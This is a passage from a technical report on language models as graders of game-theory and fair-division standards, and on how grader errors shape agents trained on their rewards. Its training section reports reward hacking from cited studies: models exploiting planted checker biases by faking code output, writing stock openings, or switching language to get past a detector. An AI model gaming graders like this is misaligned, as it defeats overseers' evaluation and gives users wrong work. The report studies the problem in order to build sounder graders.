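Hosseini and Khanna then gave the models a menu of allocations, so they no longer had to search for one. GPT-4o now chose the perfectly equal allocation more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it in over 70% of its answers overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 still almost never did. When a second menu contained only unequal options, GPT-4o picked the least unequal, with payoffs of (45,45,25), 89 times out of 100, while Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most unequal, (92,45,20), 93 times.

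With the same people and goods, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored equality when they chose from a menu and neglected it when they proposed allocations themselves. Choosing is closer to grading, but the choices are not obviously better. In the problem where everyone could get 45, the menu also included an envy-free allocation that made everyone better off, with payoffs of (48,60,52). Both models still called the equal division the fairest more than 80% of the time. The prompts for proposals said there were no correct answers, so this is a disagreement about fairness, but the same choice would be a mistake for a grader told to look for Pareto efficiency.

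Some behavior is hard to defend under any standard. In one problem with six goods, when the prompt also fixed the format of the answer, Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed the same allocation 99 times out of 100. After the researchers shuffled the order of the goods, it proposed that allocation 7 times. In another problem, two people both valued one good at 60 and the other at 40, and there were 50 units of money to share. Giving 15 to the person with the better good and 35 to the other leaves both with 75. All the models except GPT-4o split the money equally, which leaves one person with 85 and the other with 65, so the second envies the first. The labelers in *Fair Like Us?* were prone to the same confusion of fairness with an equal split.

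The evidence that models are good at finding envy-free divisions is weaker than it may appear. *Fair Like Us?* cites Hosseini and Khanna, and Hua and colleagues' 2024 work on negotiation games, as showing that models do this at least as well as people, but in Hosseini and Khanna's own totals, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than people.

### When the prompt states the standard

In the experiments so far, the models were free to decide what fairness meant. In another experiment, Hosseini and Khanna asked for particular standards, which makes it possible to count errors against a definition. One version of the prompt set the standard as an objective and described it in words. For envy-freeness, it asked for an allocation in which each individual likes their own bundle best. The other version gave the model a persona that "cares" about the standard. The table averages the results over four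 problems for each standard, with the objective first and the persona second.

| Responses that met the standard | Perfectly equal | Rawlsian maximin | Envy-free | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17%, 18% | 48%, 37% | 34%, 26% | 48%, 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5%, 3% | 62%, 31% | 28%, 25% | 95%, 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1%, 4% | 27%, 16% | 15%, 20% | 71%, 65% |
| Llama 3 | 2%, 1% | 12%, 5% | 6%, 6% | 63%, 68% |

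A suitable allocation existed every time, so in these cases the models failed to do what the prompt asked. But failing to find an allocation is only weak evidence about how well a model grades one. Total welfare was by far the easiest standard because a model can consider each good separately and give it to whoever values it most. The other three standards depend on whole bundles, so a model that always assigned goods one at a time would seem skilled at total welfare and incompetent at the rest. Stating the objective usually worked better than using the persona for Rawlsian maximin, but neither version was consistently better for the other standards.

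In one of its explanations, GPT-4o used a procedure that didn't implement the fairness standard it had named, and also made an error in comparing numbers. The prompt asked for the fairest way to divide four goods among three people. Under the label "Max-Min Fair Allocation", GPT-4o gave each person one good, for payoffs of 47, 48 and 20. It then gave the remaining good to the person with 47, wrongly describing that person as having the lower total, which made the final payoffs (52,48,20). If it had compared the totals correctly, the last good would have gone to the third person, for payoffs of (47,48,43). That division is envy-free, but it isn't the Rawlsian maximin, since another division gives everyone 45.

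Cookson and colleagues tested the effect of wording on a larger scale, using randomly generated problems with up to ten people. They told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to propose allocations without giving any reasoning, then scored each allocation on how close it came to EF1. For every pair of people, they divided the value of the first person's share by the value of the second person's share minus one good, chosen to make the ratio as high as possible. The score was the lowest ratio across all pairs, capped at 1.

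When the prompt asked only for a "fair" allocation, the models averaged 92% to 94% of the highest possible total welfare but only 17% to 36% on the EF1 score. An algorithm that maximizes the product of payoffs averaged 86% on welfare and 100% on EF1, so the models' allocations were much less fair between individuals for a slightly higher total. These results look worse than Hosseini and Khanna's, probably in large part because the test problems were different. In a small problem, giving people their favorite goods can easily leave nobody envious. In the random problems, some people had generally larger values than others, so a model that gave each good to whoever valued it most gave those people nearly everything. The more people's total values differed, the lower the models' EF1 scores were.

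Cookson and colleagues then tested two other versions of the goal. One prompt introduced EF1 as a fairness criterion and defined it mathematically. The other posed the same task as a problem about sets and numbers, without mentioning fairness, goods or people. The definition raised the EF1 scores of all three models, but the scores still fell as the totals became more unequal. With the purely mathematical prompt, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed steady. The researchers conclude that the word "fairness" leads models to mix the stated criterion with other ideas of fairness, and they recommend leaving the word out.

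That advice is plausible for graders too, and easy to try, but the evidence for it is limited. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept favoring total welfare under the mathematical prompt. The prompt also removed both the allocation story and the word "fairness", so either change could have been responsible. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah's *Don't Try This at Home*, an earlier version of the work, used different random problems. In that version, explicitly asking for EF1 improved only GPT-4o's EF1 scores.

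## Training agents toward an objective given by name

When a developer uses a grader's verdicts as rewards, training pushes the agent toward whatever the grader accepts. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections therefore have very different consequences, even though they lower the grader's accuracy score equally.

### What an agent learns from a yes or a no

Suppose an agent faces one game, played once, and picks the outcome directly, as the agents in Kwon and colleagues' experiment did. Let A be the set of outcomes the grader accepts and C the set of outcomes that are actually correct. The agent gets 1 for an outcome in A and 0 for any other. If it picks outcome x with probability p(x), its expected reward is

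Σ p(x) over all x in A,

which is simply the probability of picking an accepted outcome. The highest possible value is 1, and the agent reaches it only by never picking anything outside A. So an agent that maximizes its reward ends up somewhere in A, and the reward gives it no reason to prefer one member of A to another.

- If A contains only correct outcomes and at least one of them, the agent learns correct behavior, however many correct outcomes the grader missed.
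- If A contains even one wrong outcome, the agent may settle on it.
- If A is empty, every choice earns 0 and the agent learns nothing.

As a result, a less accurate grader can train a better agent. In Chicken, for example, a grader for Pareto efficiency that accepts only (2,2) wrongly rejects two of the four outcomes, but its agent always behaves correctly. A grader that accepts every outcome is wrong only about the crash, but its agent may learn to crash. This is how Kwon and colleagues' agents could be more accurate than the labels they learned from.

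How an agent learns affects which accepted outcome it settles on. A program that repeats whatever has worked may stick with the first accepted outcome it finds. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical paper on training with unreliable checkers, models learning as a kind of natural selection. In the simplest such model, an outcome's probability grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. All accepted outcomes earn the same reward, so the ratios between their probabilities stay constant. If the grader accepts only (2,2) and crashing, an agent that starts out choosing (2,2) 30% of the time and crashing 10% of the time ends up crashing 25% of the time.

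The same reasoning shows which kinds of conceptual slippage are dangerous in training:

| Standard named | Standard applied | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | highest total | only efficient outcomes |
| Highest total | Pareto efficiency | lone defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for a total of 5 instead of 6 |
| Rawlsian maximin | security play | mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
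| EF1 | envy-freeness | only EF1 allocations, or nothing if no allocation is envy-free |

A grader that counts an outcome as Pareto efficient only if it has the highest total payoff will fail many accuracy tests, because it rejects efficient outcomes with lower totals. But every outcome it rewards is efficient. A grader that rewards inefficient outcomes can teach an agent the wrong behavior.

### Random errors and fixed errors

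The discussion so far assumes that the grader's verdict on each outcome never changes, as was true of Kwon and colleagues' stored labels. A grader that makes random errors is much safer. Suppose it accepts correct outcomes with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, with a fresh draw each time. If acceptance gives a reward of 1 and rejection gives 0, the average reward is t for a correct outcome and f for a wrong one, so correct behavior is rewarded more whenever t is greater than f. With t = 0.6 and f = 0.3, the agent gets no reward for 40% of its correct choices, but their average reward is still twice that of wrong ones.

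*Rate or Fate?* reaches the same condition for language models. When t − f is positive, random errors mainly slow learning. In practice, though, the two kinds of error don't do quite equal harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a code-generation experiment with t − f at 0.3. Models scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections, 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, and 20.8 with no errors.

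Average error rates can hide a dangerous error that a grader repeats on the same outcome. Suppose a ten-by-ten game has 10 efficient outcomes, and a grader always accepts those 10 and one of the other 90. Its t is 1 and its f is about 0.01, which looks nearly perfect, but an agent could settle permanently on the one inefficient outcome it accepts. If the grader instead accepted each of the 90 inefficient outcomes at random 1% of the time, the agent would learn to avoid them all.

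### How training exploits a grader

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this distinction by planting errors in a checker that knew the right answers. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors delayed training but did not much change the final result, and neither did rejecting correct answers in a particular format. Accepting wrong answers did far more damage. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" and 0.6% when it accepted any answer containing "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

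Both words guaranteed a reward, but they affected the models' behavior differently. A model can write "Certainly" and still do the sum properly. However, the training method learns by comparing several answers to the same question, so progress stalls once all of them earn full marks. To get "python" into its answers, a model began writing computer code and making up the output. The single-game result above leaves out the milder case, where a long answer contains both a trick and a correct solution, because two drivers can't crash and swerve at the same time.

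A checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed training. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct value, and training stalled. When Egashira and colleagues limited the accepted range to one side, the checker initially accepted fewer wrong answers, but the results were worse, probably because the models learned to aim too high or too low.

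Language models used as judges tend to make the more dangerous error, which is accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of math problems a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. In another study they cite, a model learned that its judge approved of stock openings, and 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a testbed for studying such weaknesses by planting biases in a judge. In one such experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, models exploited six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps.

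Some false acceptances do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming tasks whose tests were known to accept some incorrect programs. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training in any of three model families, and it shrank in one. Close to half of the reward for those programs still went to real bugs, mostly on tasks where the researchers could have predicted the problem. A model has to make an error fairly often before training can reinforce it, and a bug that one test misses may be hard to repeat on other tasks.

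None of these studies trained agents on Nash equilibrium or envy-freeness. Most of the studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey involve mathematics, and 44 of the 46 that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Still, an agent can probably exploit a grader more easily in a matrix game than in a programming task, because it will try all four of the game's outcomes within a few dozen steps, including any that the grader wrongly accepts.

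### When missed outcomes matter

In the single game, rejecting correct outcomes does no harm as long as the grader accepts one. But when an agent has to handle many situations, it learns nothing about any kind of game in which the grader rejects every correct answer. Wrong rejections can also teach strange habits. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected all correct answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by repeating English words. Similarly, a grader that recognized only equal splits as efficient could train an agent to insist on equal splits everywhere.

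Long interactions make it harder for an agent to find outcomes the grader accepts. Suppose a game lasts ten rounds, each with four equally likely outcomes, and the agent gets a reward only if the grader accepts all ten outcomes. If the grader accepts three of the four outcomes in each round, an agent playing at random succeeds about 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). If it accepts only one, the chance is about one in a million (0.25¹⁰), and the agent may never receive a reward to learn from.

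Kwon and colleagues' other tasks fit this pattern. In their negotiation task, which could last up to 100 steps, GPT-3's labels were 90% accurate, but agents trained on them were only 80% accurate. Agents trained on the true reward reached 84%, so the difficulty of the task explained most of the shortfall. For one objective, never repeating a proposal, Kwon and colleagues compared GPT-3 with a small classifier that answered "no" 96% of the time. The two labeled with similar accuracy because about 70% of the negotiations did fail the standard. But the agent trained with the classifier did much worse because it was rarely rewarded.

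The choice among efficient outcomes matters too, especially when the agent controls only one player. Suppose a grader that makes no mistakes rewards P1 whenever a game of Chicken ends efficiently. If P1 swerves, the result is (2,2) or (1,3), and both are efficient. If P1 stays on course, the players may crash, which is inefficient. P1 therefore learns to swerve every time, and an opponent who notices can stay on course and get 3 while P1 gets 1. With the same reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma, P1 learns to cooperate unconditionally, even against a player who always defects and leaves P1 with nothing.

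### Three ways for a named objective to fail

In the simplest failure, the grader misapplies the concept. Suppose a developer asks for Rawlsian maximin in Chicken and the grader compares total payoffs instead. It will accept (2,2), (1,3) and (3,1), which all total 4. An agent may then settle on (1,3), leaving P1 with 1 when both players could have had 2.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this failure with written criteria in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, and a language model graded which criteria each answer met. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the trained model's newly gained credits three stronger models unanimously rejected. With the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, the share of rejected credits in medicine rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between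 15% and 21%.

About 8% of the wrong credits were conceptual slippage, in which the grader accepted a related but different concept. Another 33% came from two-part criteria where the grader gave credit for meeting only one part. This error is easy to make with game theory standards because many of them have several parts. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium only if no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and a Pareto improvement must help at least one player and hurt none.

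In the second failure, the grader applies the concept correctly, but the concept is a bad choice. In Chicken, for example, a crash satisfies equality because both players get 0. An agent trained toward equality could therefore learn to crash, and a more accurate grader wouldn't prevent this.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar problem after they switched to the stronger grader. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the medical criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the criteria. Around 90% of the criteria's weight went to things an answer should include, so the trained model wrote longer and more complete answers that contained more mistakes. Both sets of judgments came from language models, so the figures show a conflict between two ways of judging more than what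 people would prefer.

Nash equilibrium can also be a bad objective. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) models AI agents that run social media accounts and decide which groups of people to align with. An agent gains from reaching large groups and loses from being inconsistent or resembling other agents. In some equilibria, every agent ignores the same groups.

A small version of their model shows why. Suppose there are two agents and two groups, with 90% and 10% of the population. Siding with a group is worth twice its share of the population, minus 1 if the other agent also sides with it. The example omits the consistency term, which is the same for every choice when there are only two groups. If the other agent sides with the majority, doing the same is worth 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, while siding with the minority is worth 0.2. Both agents siding with the majority is therefore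 an equilibrium, and a correct grader would accept it even though neither agent sides with the minority. If the penalty for overlap rose above 1.6, one of the agents would gain by switching. Wang, Pan and colleagues propose changing incentives in this way.

The third failure occurs when one name covers several concepts:

| Name | Possible meaning | Outcomes accepted in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| "fair" | equal payoffs | (2,2), (0,0) |
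| "fair" | Rawlsian maximin | (2,2) |
| "optimal" | Pareto-optimal | (2,2), (1,3), (3,1) |
| "optimal" | best for P1 | (3,1) |
| "maximin" | Rawlsian maximin | (2,2) |
| "maximin" | each player plays for security | (2,2) |

Some of these ambiguities are harmless in some games. The two meanings of "maximin" conflict in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Chicken. In Chicken, a grader that switched at random between the two meanings of "fair" would always accept (2,2) but accept the crash only some of the time, so the agent would learn to swerve. If the grader always used "fair" to mean equal payoffs, it would accept both outcomes every time, and the agent could learn to crash.

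### GTAlign and its computed reward

*GTAlign* gives an assistant a formula to maximize. It treats a conversation as a game in which the user can ask a vague or a detailed question, and the assistant can answer, ask for clarification, or answer and add a question of its own. The reward for each response is

W = √(U × L),

where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. The formula favors balance. Welfare levels of 0.5 and 0.5 give a reward of 0.5, but 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.3, and if either side gets nothing, the reward is zero. U and L are weighted sums with weights chosen before training:

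| Component | Weight in U | Weight in L |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Suitable length | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Short reasoning | 0.3 | none |
| Required format | none | 0.2 |
| Quality of the payoff matrix | none | 0.2 |

No user supplies any of these numbers during training. The formula is exact, but another language model, Qwen3-32B, provides most of the score for answer quality, the largest component on both sides. The label "the model's welfare" is also an overstatement, because the term measures things the developers want, such as a response in the required format.

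GTAlign also uses a second set of payoffs, which the assistant makes up. Before responding, the assistant estimates how good each combination of moves would be for the user and for itself, on a scale of roughly −5 to 5, then picks a move from the resulting matrix. During training, it sometimes gave both sides identical payoffs in every cell, which removed any conflict between them and made the matrix trivial to solve. GTAlign therefore rewards matrices in which the two sides' payoffs differ.

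Even this project uses "social welfare" for two different objectives. The paper defines it as the geometric mean √(U × L), but the training prompt's rule is to maximize the *sum* of the two payoffs and break ties in the user's favor. The two rules select different outcomes in Chicken. If P1 is the assistant and P2 is the user, the geometric mean selects (2,2). Under the prompt's rule, three outcomes tie at 4 and the tie-break selects (1,3).

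The scores for harmful requests are also inconsistent. In the description of the reward, a plain refusal scores 0.5 for quality and an answer that redirects the user to something safe scores 1. The judge's printed instructions reverse these scores but still describe redirection as the preferred behavior. For a response with full marks on everything else, the lower score would reduce W from 1 to √(0.75 × 0.8), or about 0.77, so training on the printed version would clearly favor refusing without offering help. The trained model offered safe alternatives for 98% of harmful requests, which suggests that training used the scores in the description.

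GTAlign beat the best alternative reward by an average of 7.2% on its own measure of social welfare, which is unsurprising because that measure was also its training reward. A model trained on U alone achieved higher user welfare on three of the four datasets. Three people also rated responses from one to five, and GTAlign's model averaged 4.15, against 3.73 for a version trained by imitation and 3.46 for the original. These ratings are better evidence that the training improved the assistant, but they don't show that the welfare formula was the reason, because the raters didn't score models trained on other rewards.

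An explicit formula has an advantage over a name because people can inspect and change it. After the assistant wrote its payoff matrix, the researchers paused it, subtracted a penalty for extra text from the user's payoffs, and let it continue. Without any retraining, the assistant switched from asking a clarifying question to answering directly. The researchers acknowledge that a company could use the same method to favor its own profits over its users.

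### Choosing between a name, a definition, examples and a formula

| Specification | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Name | short, and usable across many tasks | the model recalls a different concept |
| Written definition | settles which concept the developer means | the model misapplies it |
| Examples | work for objectives that nobody has defined | several concepts fit the same examples |
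| Formula | gives exact verdicts for the payoffs supplied | the payoffs are wrong |

Naming an objective relies on what the model already knows about it. A developer can use "Pareto-efficient" equally well in prompts about drivers, leases or treasure, without rewriting it for each. A name is also the easiest specification for someone else to read and question. However, nobody can see which definition the model uses unless the prompt asks for it. Kwon and colleagues' prompt did ask, and the answer showed that the model's definition of maximin was wrong.

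A written definition removes that uncertainty and takes little effort to add. But Pan and colleagues' models broke a Pareto rule that their instructions stated in full, at least until the researchers turned reasoning on. Defining EF1 helped the models that Cookson and colleagues tested, but it didn't make the allocations reliably fair. A definition also can't fix a bad choice of objective, and Mahmoud and colleagues' criteria were bad objectives even though they were much more detailed than a name.

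Examples are most useful for objectives like "negotiate politely", which have no agreed definition. In a game about accepting or rejecting a split of money, GPT-3 labeled new cases accurately after a single example with an explanation. When Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation, labeling accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points and the agents' accuracy by about 29. In their pilot study, ten people picked a negotiating style and labeled three examples of it. People rated the resulting agents 3.7 out of 5 for matching the style, and rated agents trained on reversed labels 1.6.

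Examples can easily fit several textbook standards at once. If a developer labels (2,2) in Chicken as good and the crash as bad, the labels fit Pareto efficiency, total welfare and Rawlsian maximin. Labeling (1,3) as good rules out maximin, but separating the other two requires a case from another game where they differ, such as lone defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A formula defines the concept exactly and always gives the right verdict if the payoffs are right. It can also reward partial progress, as exploitability does for Nash equilibrium. But recording one driver's payoffs in smaller units can change which outcome has the highest total, and the formula does not detect the error.

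No study appears to have compared all four methods on the same objective, so the choice depends mostly on what information the developer has. A developer with a trustworthy payoff table has little reason to ask a language model for a judgment, because a short program can compute it. Naming the objective is most useful when the behavior is described in a conversation or story without payoffs. A formula could still be used there, but someone would have to invent the payoffs first, and in GTAlign language models did much of that work.

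## Making and testing a dependable grader

When behavior is described in a story instead of a payoff table, a developer can have a language model turn the story into a table and an ordinary program apply the definition to it.

### A model that reads and a program that judges

Suppose a grader receives this account. Two food trucks, A and B, both set up in the park and earned $200 each. If either truck had moved to the station, it would have earned $150, and the one left in the park would have earned $350.

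The model first extracts the players, their options and their payoffs, and records the phrase each number came from. If the account gives no number, the model leaves a blank.

| | B: park | B: station |
|---|---|---|
| **A: park** | 200, 200 | 350, 150 |
| **A: station** | 150, 350 | ? |

A program then tests the outcome in which both trucks chose the park:

- Nash equilibrium: yes. Either truck would drop from 200 to 150 by moving alone.
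- Highest total welfare: no. The total is 400, and it would be 500 with one truck in each place.
- Pareto-efficient: undetermined. If one truck moved, that truck would lose, but nobody knows what the two would earn if both moved.

Finally, the model reports the missing information, which is what each truck would earn if both parked at the station. The outcome is inefficient only if neither would earn less than $200 there and at least one would earn more. The model also lists its assumptions, such as that the trucks had nowhere else to park, because a third location could overturn the first verdict.

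For larger games or games with hidden information, the program can be an existing solver such as Gambit, which Deng and colleagues used with their translated games.

This design removes several errors described earlier. The definition is in the program, so the grader can't use the wrong definition of "maximin" or add up payoffs when the question is about efficiency. It also can't skip an alternative or make an arithmetic mistake, and the same table always gets the same verdict.

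The payoff table can still be wrong. If a model copies each payoff correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all eight payoffs in a two-by-two game right 85% of the time, but all 200 in a ten-by-ten game less than 2% of the time. Not every wrong payoff changes a verdict, but large tables should come directly from data whenever possible.

Automatic feedback catches some of these mistakes. When Deng and colleagues returned the program's error messages to GPT-4o, the number of games it translated correctly in all five tries rose from 9 to 11 out of 18. But error messages only reveal code that doesn't run, and a table with two payoffs swapped still runs. Deng and colleagues suggest automating part of their manual check by comparing simple features, such as the number of players and possible outcomes. For a small game, a person can also check eight payoffs against the text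 faster than they could audit a page of reasoning.

The verdict should go straight from the program to whoever uses it, because a model asked to pass it on could misreport it.

### How much tools help

No study appears to have measured how much this design improves verdicts on Nash equilibrium, Pareto efficiency or envy-freeness. The closest evidence comes from models that judge other material. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) let judges write and run code while assessing answers to problems with checkable solutions.

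| Judge | Accuracy, scoring answers separately | Accuracy, choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with code | 56.7% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-8B trained to judge with code | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with code | 67.1% | 78.0% |

The small Qwen model did not benefit from the tool until Xu and colleagues trained the model, while the stronger Gemini model improved without that training. Part of Qwen's gain came from learning to judge, but judges trained on the same data without code did worse on reasoning tasks.

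Code helped, for example, when the task was to write a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 O's. Without code, Qwen3-8B counted 23 O's in the first letter and 20 in the second, then preferred the second because it supposedly had more. The trained judge's code counted 58 and 60, and found that the second letter wasn't all in capitals.

Tools can also make a judge worse. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave judges web search and code execution, and measured how often they preferred the correct response in a pair. On hard programming problems, the tools raised one judge's accuracy from 38% to 72%. On easy programming problems, where strong judges were already above 97%, accuracy fell by up to 9 percentage points. Results on hard math problems were mixed.

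These results suggest that a program helps most when the check is hard for the model. A current model that reasons before answering may do so well on a two-by-two table that a program barely improves its accuracy, but the program would still produce a table that someone can inspect.

Similarly, in *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026), agents played the detective game Clue almost perfectly once an outside tool kept track of what they could deduce.

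### Asking for a counterexample

A developer who can't build a solver can put the full definition in the prompt and require the grader to look for a counterexample before it approves anything. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) defines a counterexample as an input that meets a claim's conditions but makes its conclusion false. What counts as one depends on the standard:

| Claim | Counterexample |
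|---|---|
| This profile is a Nash equilibrium | a player and a strategy that would pay that player more |
| This outcome is Pareto-efficient | a feasible outcome that helps someone and hurts no one |
| This allocation is envy-free | a person and a share they value above their own |

A short program can check a proposed counterexample if the payoffs are available, which prevents most wrong rejections. Wrong acceptances are harder to prevent because the grader may have missed a counterexample, and they do the most damage in training.

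Repeating the search reduces the number of missed counterexamples. If one search finds an existing counterexample 70% of the time, three independent searches all miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3³). The extra searches don't add wrong rejections as long as a program checks each proposal. But a model may miss the same alternative every time, so it is safer to have the model go through a numbered list of alternatives and name who would lose from each.

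*Learning to Disprove* (2026) uses a similar method in mathematics, where one model proposes a counterexample and a second writes a formal proof that it works. Training both models gave the best results. Nobody seems to have measured how much requiring a search improves verdicts on game-theory standards, but the near-perfect results of Pan and colleagues' reasoning models suggest that careful checking helps.

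Changing the prompt can improve accuracy about as much as adding a tool. On factual questions, Findeis and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 78% with a longer prompt that, among other things, told it to write its own answer first. With web search, accuracy was 81% using the short prompt and 80% using the long one.

### Rubrics, biases and panels

More elaborate grading instructions aren't always better. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of having models score open-ended work. The simplest put the whole rubric in one prompt. Others had a model rewrite the rubric, split it into weighted criteria, or check required items one at a time.

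RAND's main result, that the single rubric cut average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders, mostly reflects the use of a better model, because the baselines applied the same rubric with weaker models. Comparisons within one model are more informative about the method. When GPT-4.1 scored whether other models had complied with harmful requests, its average error was 10% of the scale with the single rubric, 24% with weighted criteria and 44% with a rewritten rubric. On student essays, all three methods had average errors of 13% to 14%.

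Checking items one at a time may help weaker models. On biology answers, it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26% to 16%. GPT-4.1's error rose from 12% to 14%, but with only 48 answers, that increase could be chance. Dev and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and none of the tasks had a definition as exact as Pareto efficiency. Their results are a good reason to try a short, complete definition before building something complicated, but they don't show that a grader can skip the individual comparisons.

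*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) describes earlier findings that model judges tend to favor the first option, longer responses and their own output. In Findeis and colleagues' hard programming test, judges without tools did worse than random guessing. They often preferred incorrect programs written by GPT-4 to correct ones from the original dataset, possibly because the judges were also GPT models. A grader of game outcomes rarely needs to know which agent produced an outcome or how the agent defended it, so a developer can leave both out of the prompt.

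Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. If three graders are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If all three confuse Pareto efficiency with having the highest total payoff, a majority vote won't correct that error.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more careful process to review how agents write scientific software. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 independently apply the same written categories, cite evidence and flag uncertainty. A further step resolves their disagreements with the models' identities hidden, and its instructions forbid majority voting. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends sending low-confidence judgments to a person. For a game with known payoffs, a program can settle disagreements instead.

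### Tests that reveal how a grader judges

A test should start with discriminating cases, such as efficient outcomes with low totals, or allocations with equal utilities where someone prefers another share.

The tester can then change each case in ways that have a known effect on the answer:

| Change | Correct response | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the options, each keeping its payoffs | same verdict on the same outcome | position bias |
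| Rename the players or actions | same verdict | reliance on names |
| Multiply one player's payoffs by 10 | same verdict on equilibrium and Pareto efficiency | comparing payoffs between players |
| Replace a famous game with random payoffs | similar accuracy | reliance on memory |
| Replace the table with a story | same verdict | misreading the description |
| Replace the name with a full definition | same verdict | recalling a different concept |

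A tester who reorders a payoff matrix should move whole rows or columns together with their labels. Moving individual cells, as Kwon and colleagues did, can change which outcomes are equilibria.

Rescaling can also go wrong. *GIFT* (2026) trains models on matrix games whose payoffs it varies by adding or subtracting 100 and sometimes multiplying by −1. Adding 100 to every payoff changes none of the verdicts in this report's main examples, but multiplying by −1 reverses everyone's preferences. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it gives this:

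| | P2 cooperates | P2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **P1 cooperates** | −3, −3 | 0, −5 |
| **P1 defects** | −5, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, no matter what the other does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. It is also inefficient, because both would prefer mutual defection. This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma with the labels reversed. A grader that relies on the words "cooperate" and "defect" will get both outcomes wrong, so the game is a good test case as long as the tester recalculates the answers.

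Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a grader that approved everything would pass every consistency test. Nie and colleagues found that reordering the actions or shifting and rescaling the payoffs barely changed their trained models' strategies, but the models still failed on many of the larger games.

It is easiest to compare how a grader handles stories and tables by giving it the same scenario in both forms. *GT-HarmBench* has all its scenarios both as stories and as bare payoff matrices with actions called A and B. It used them to test how models play, but a tester could ask a grader to judge the outcomes in both versions.

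Testing a grader with only a concept's name, and then with the name and full definition, helps locate the source of a mistake. If the grader fails with the name alone but passes when the definition is added, it probably recalled the wrong concept. If it fails both times, it has trouble applying the concept or reading the case. A third version of the prompt should give the definition without the name. If the grader is more accurate with this version than with the name and definition together, the name may be leading it to apply a different idea, as Cookson and colleagues suspected of the word "fairness".

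Prompt wording needs testing separately for each model. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* reports how often models bluffed under three descriptions of the same game. When its private number was low, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time with the original wording and 65% to 67% with the other two. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 58% and 59%. Only the original wording used the word "bluff", which could partly explain GPT-4o-mini's lower rate. These figures come from models playing the game, but wording could also affect a grader's verdicts.

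Testers should also check the reasons for correct verdicts. A grader might correctly say that a profile is not a Nash equilibrium, but only because the payoffs are unequal, which doesn't rule out an equilibrium. In *Solver to System* (2026), an expert reviewed explanations from models that had correctly identified faulty scientific code. The expert found a false claim about the code in four of the ten explanations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a model judge found false claims in six. In a game, a program can check the reason if the grader has to name a player who would gain by switching strategies and the strategy that would pay more.

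### When few outcomes meet the standard

A grader's accuracy can be misleading if few of the outcomes it grades meet the standard. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outcomes are Pareto-efficient, and the grader correctly classifies 90% of the efficient outcomes and 90% of the inefficient ones. It will label 180 outcomes efficient, but 90 of those will be inefficient.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
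| **100 efficient outcomes** | 90 | 10 |
| **900 inefficient outcomes** | 90 | 810 |

Half of the 180 outcomes the grader accepts are inefficient. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which a grader that rejects everything would also achieve.

In general, if a share b of outcomes meet the standard, and the grader accepts a fraction t of those and a fraction f of the rest, the share of its acceptances that are correct is

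bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

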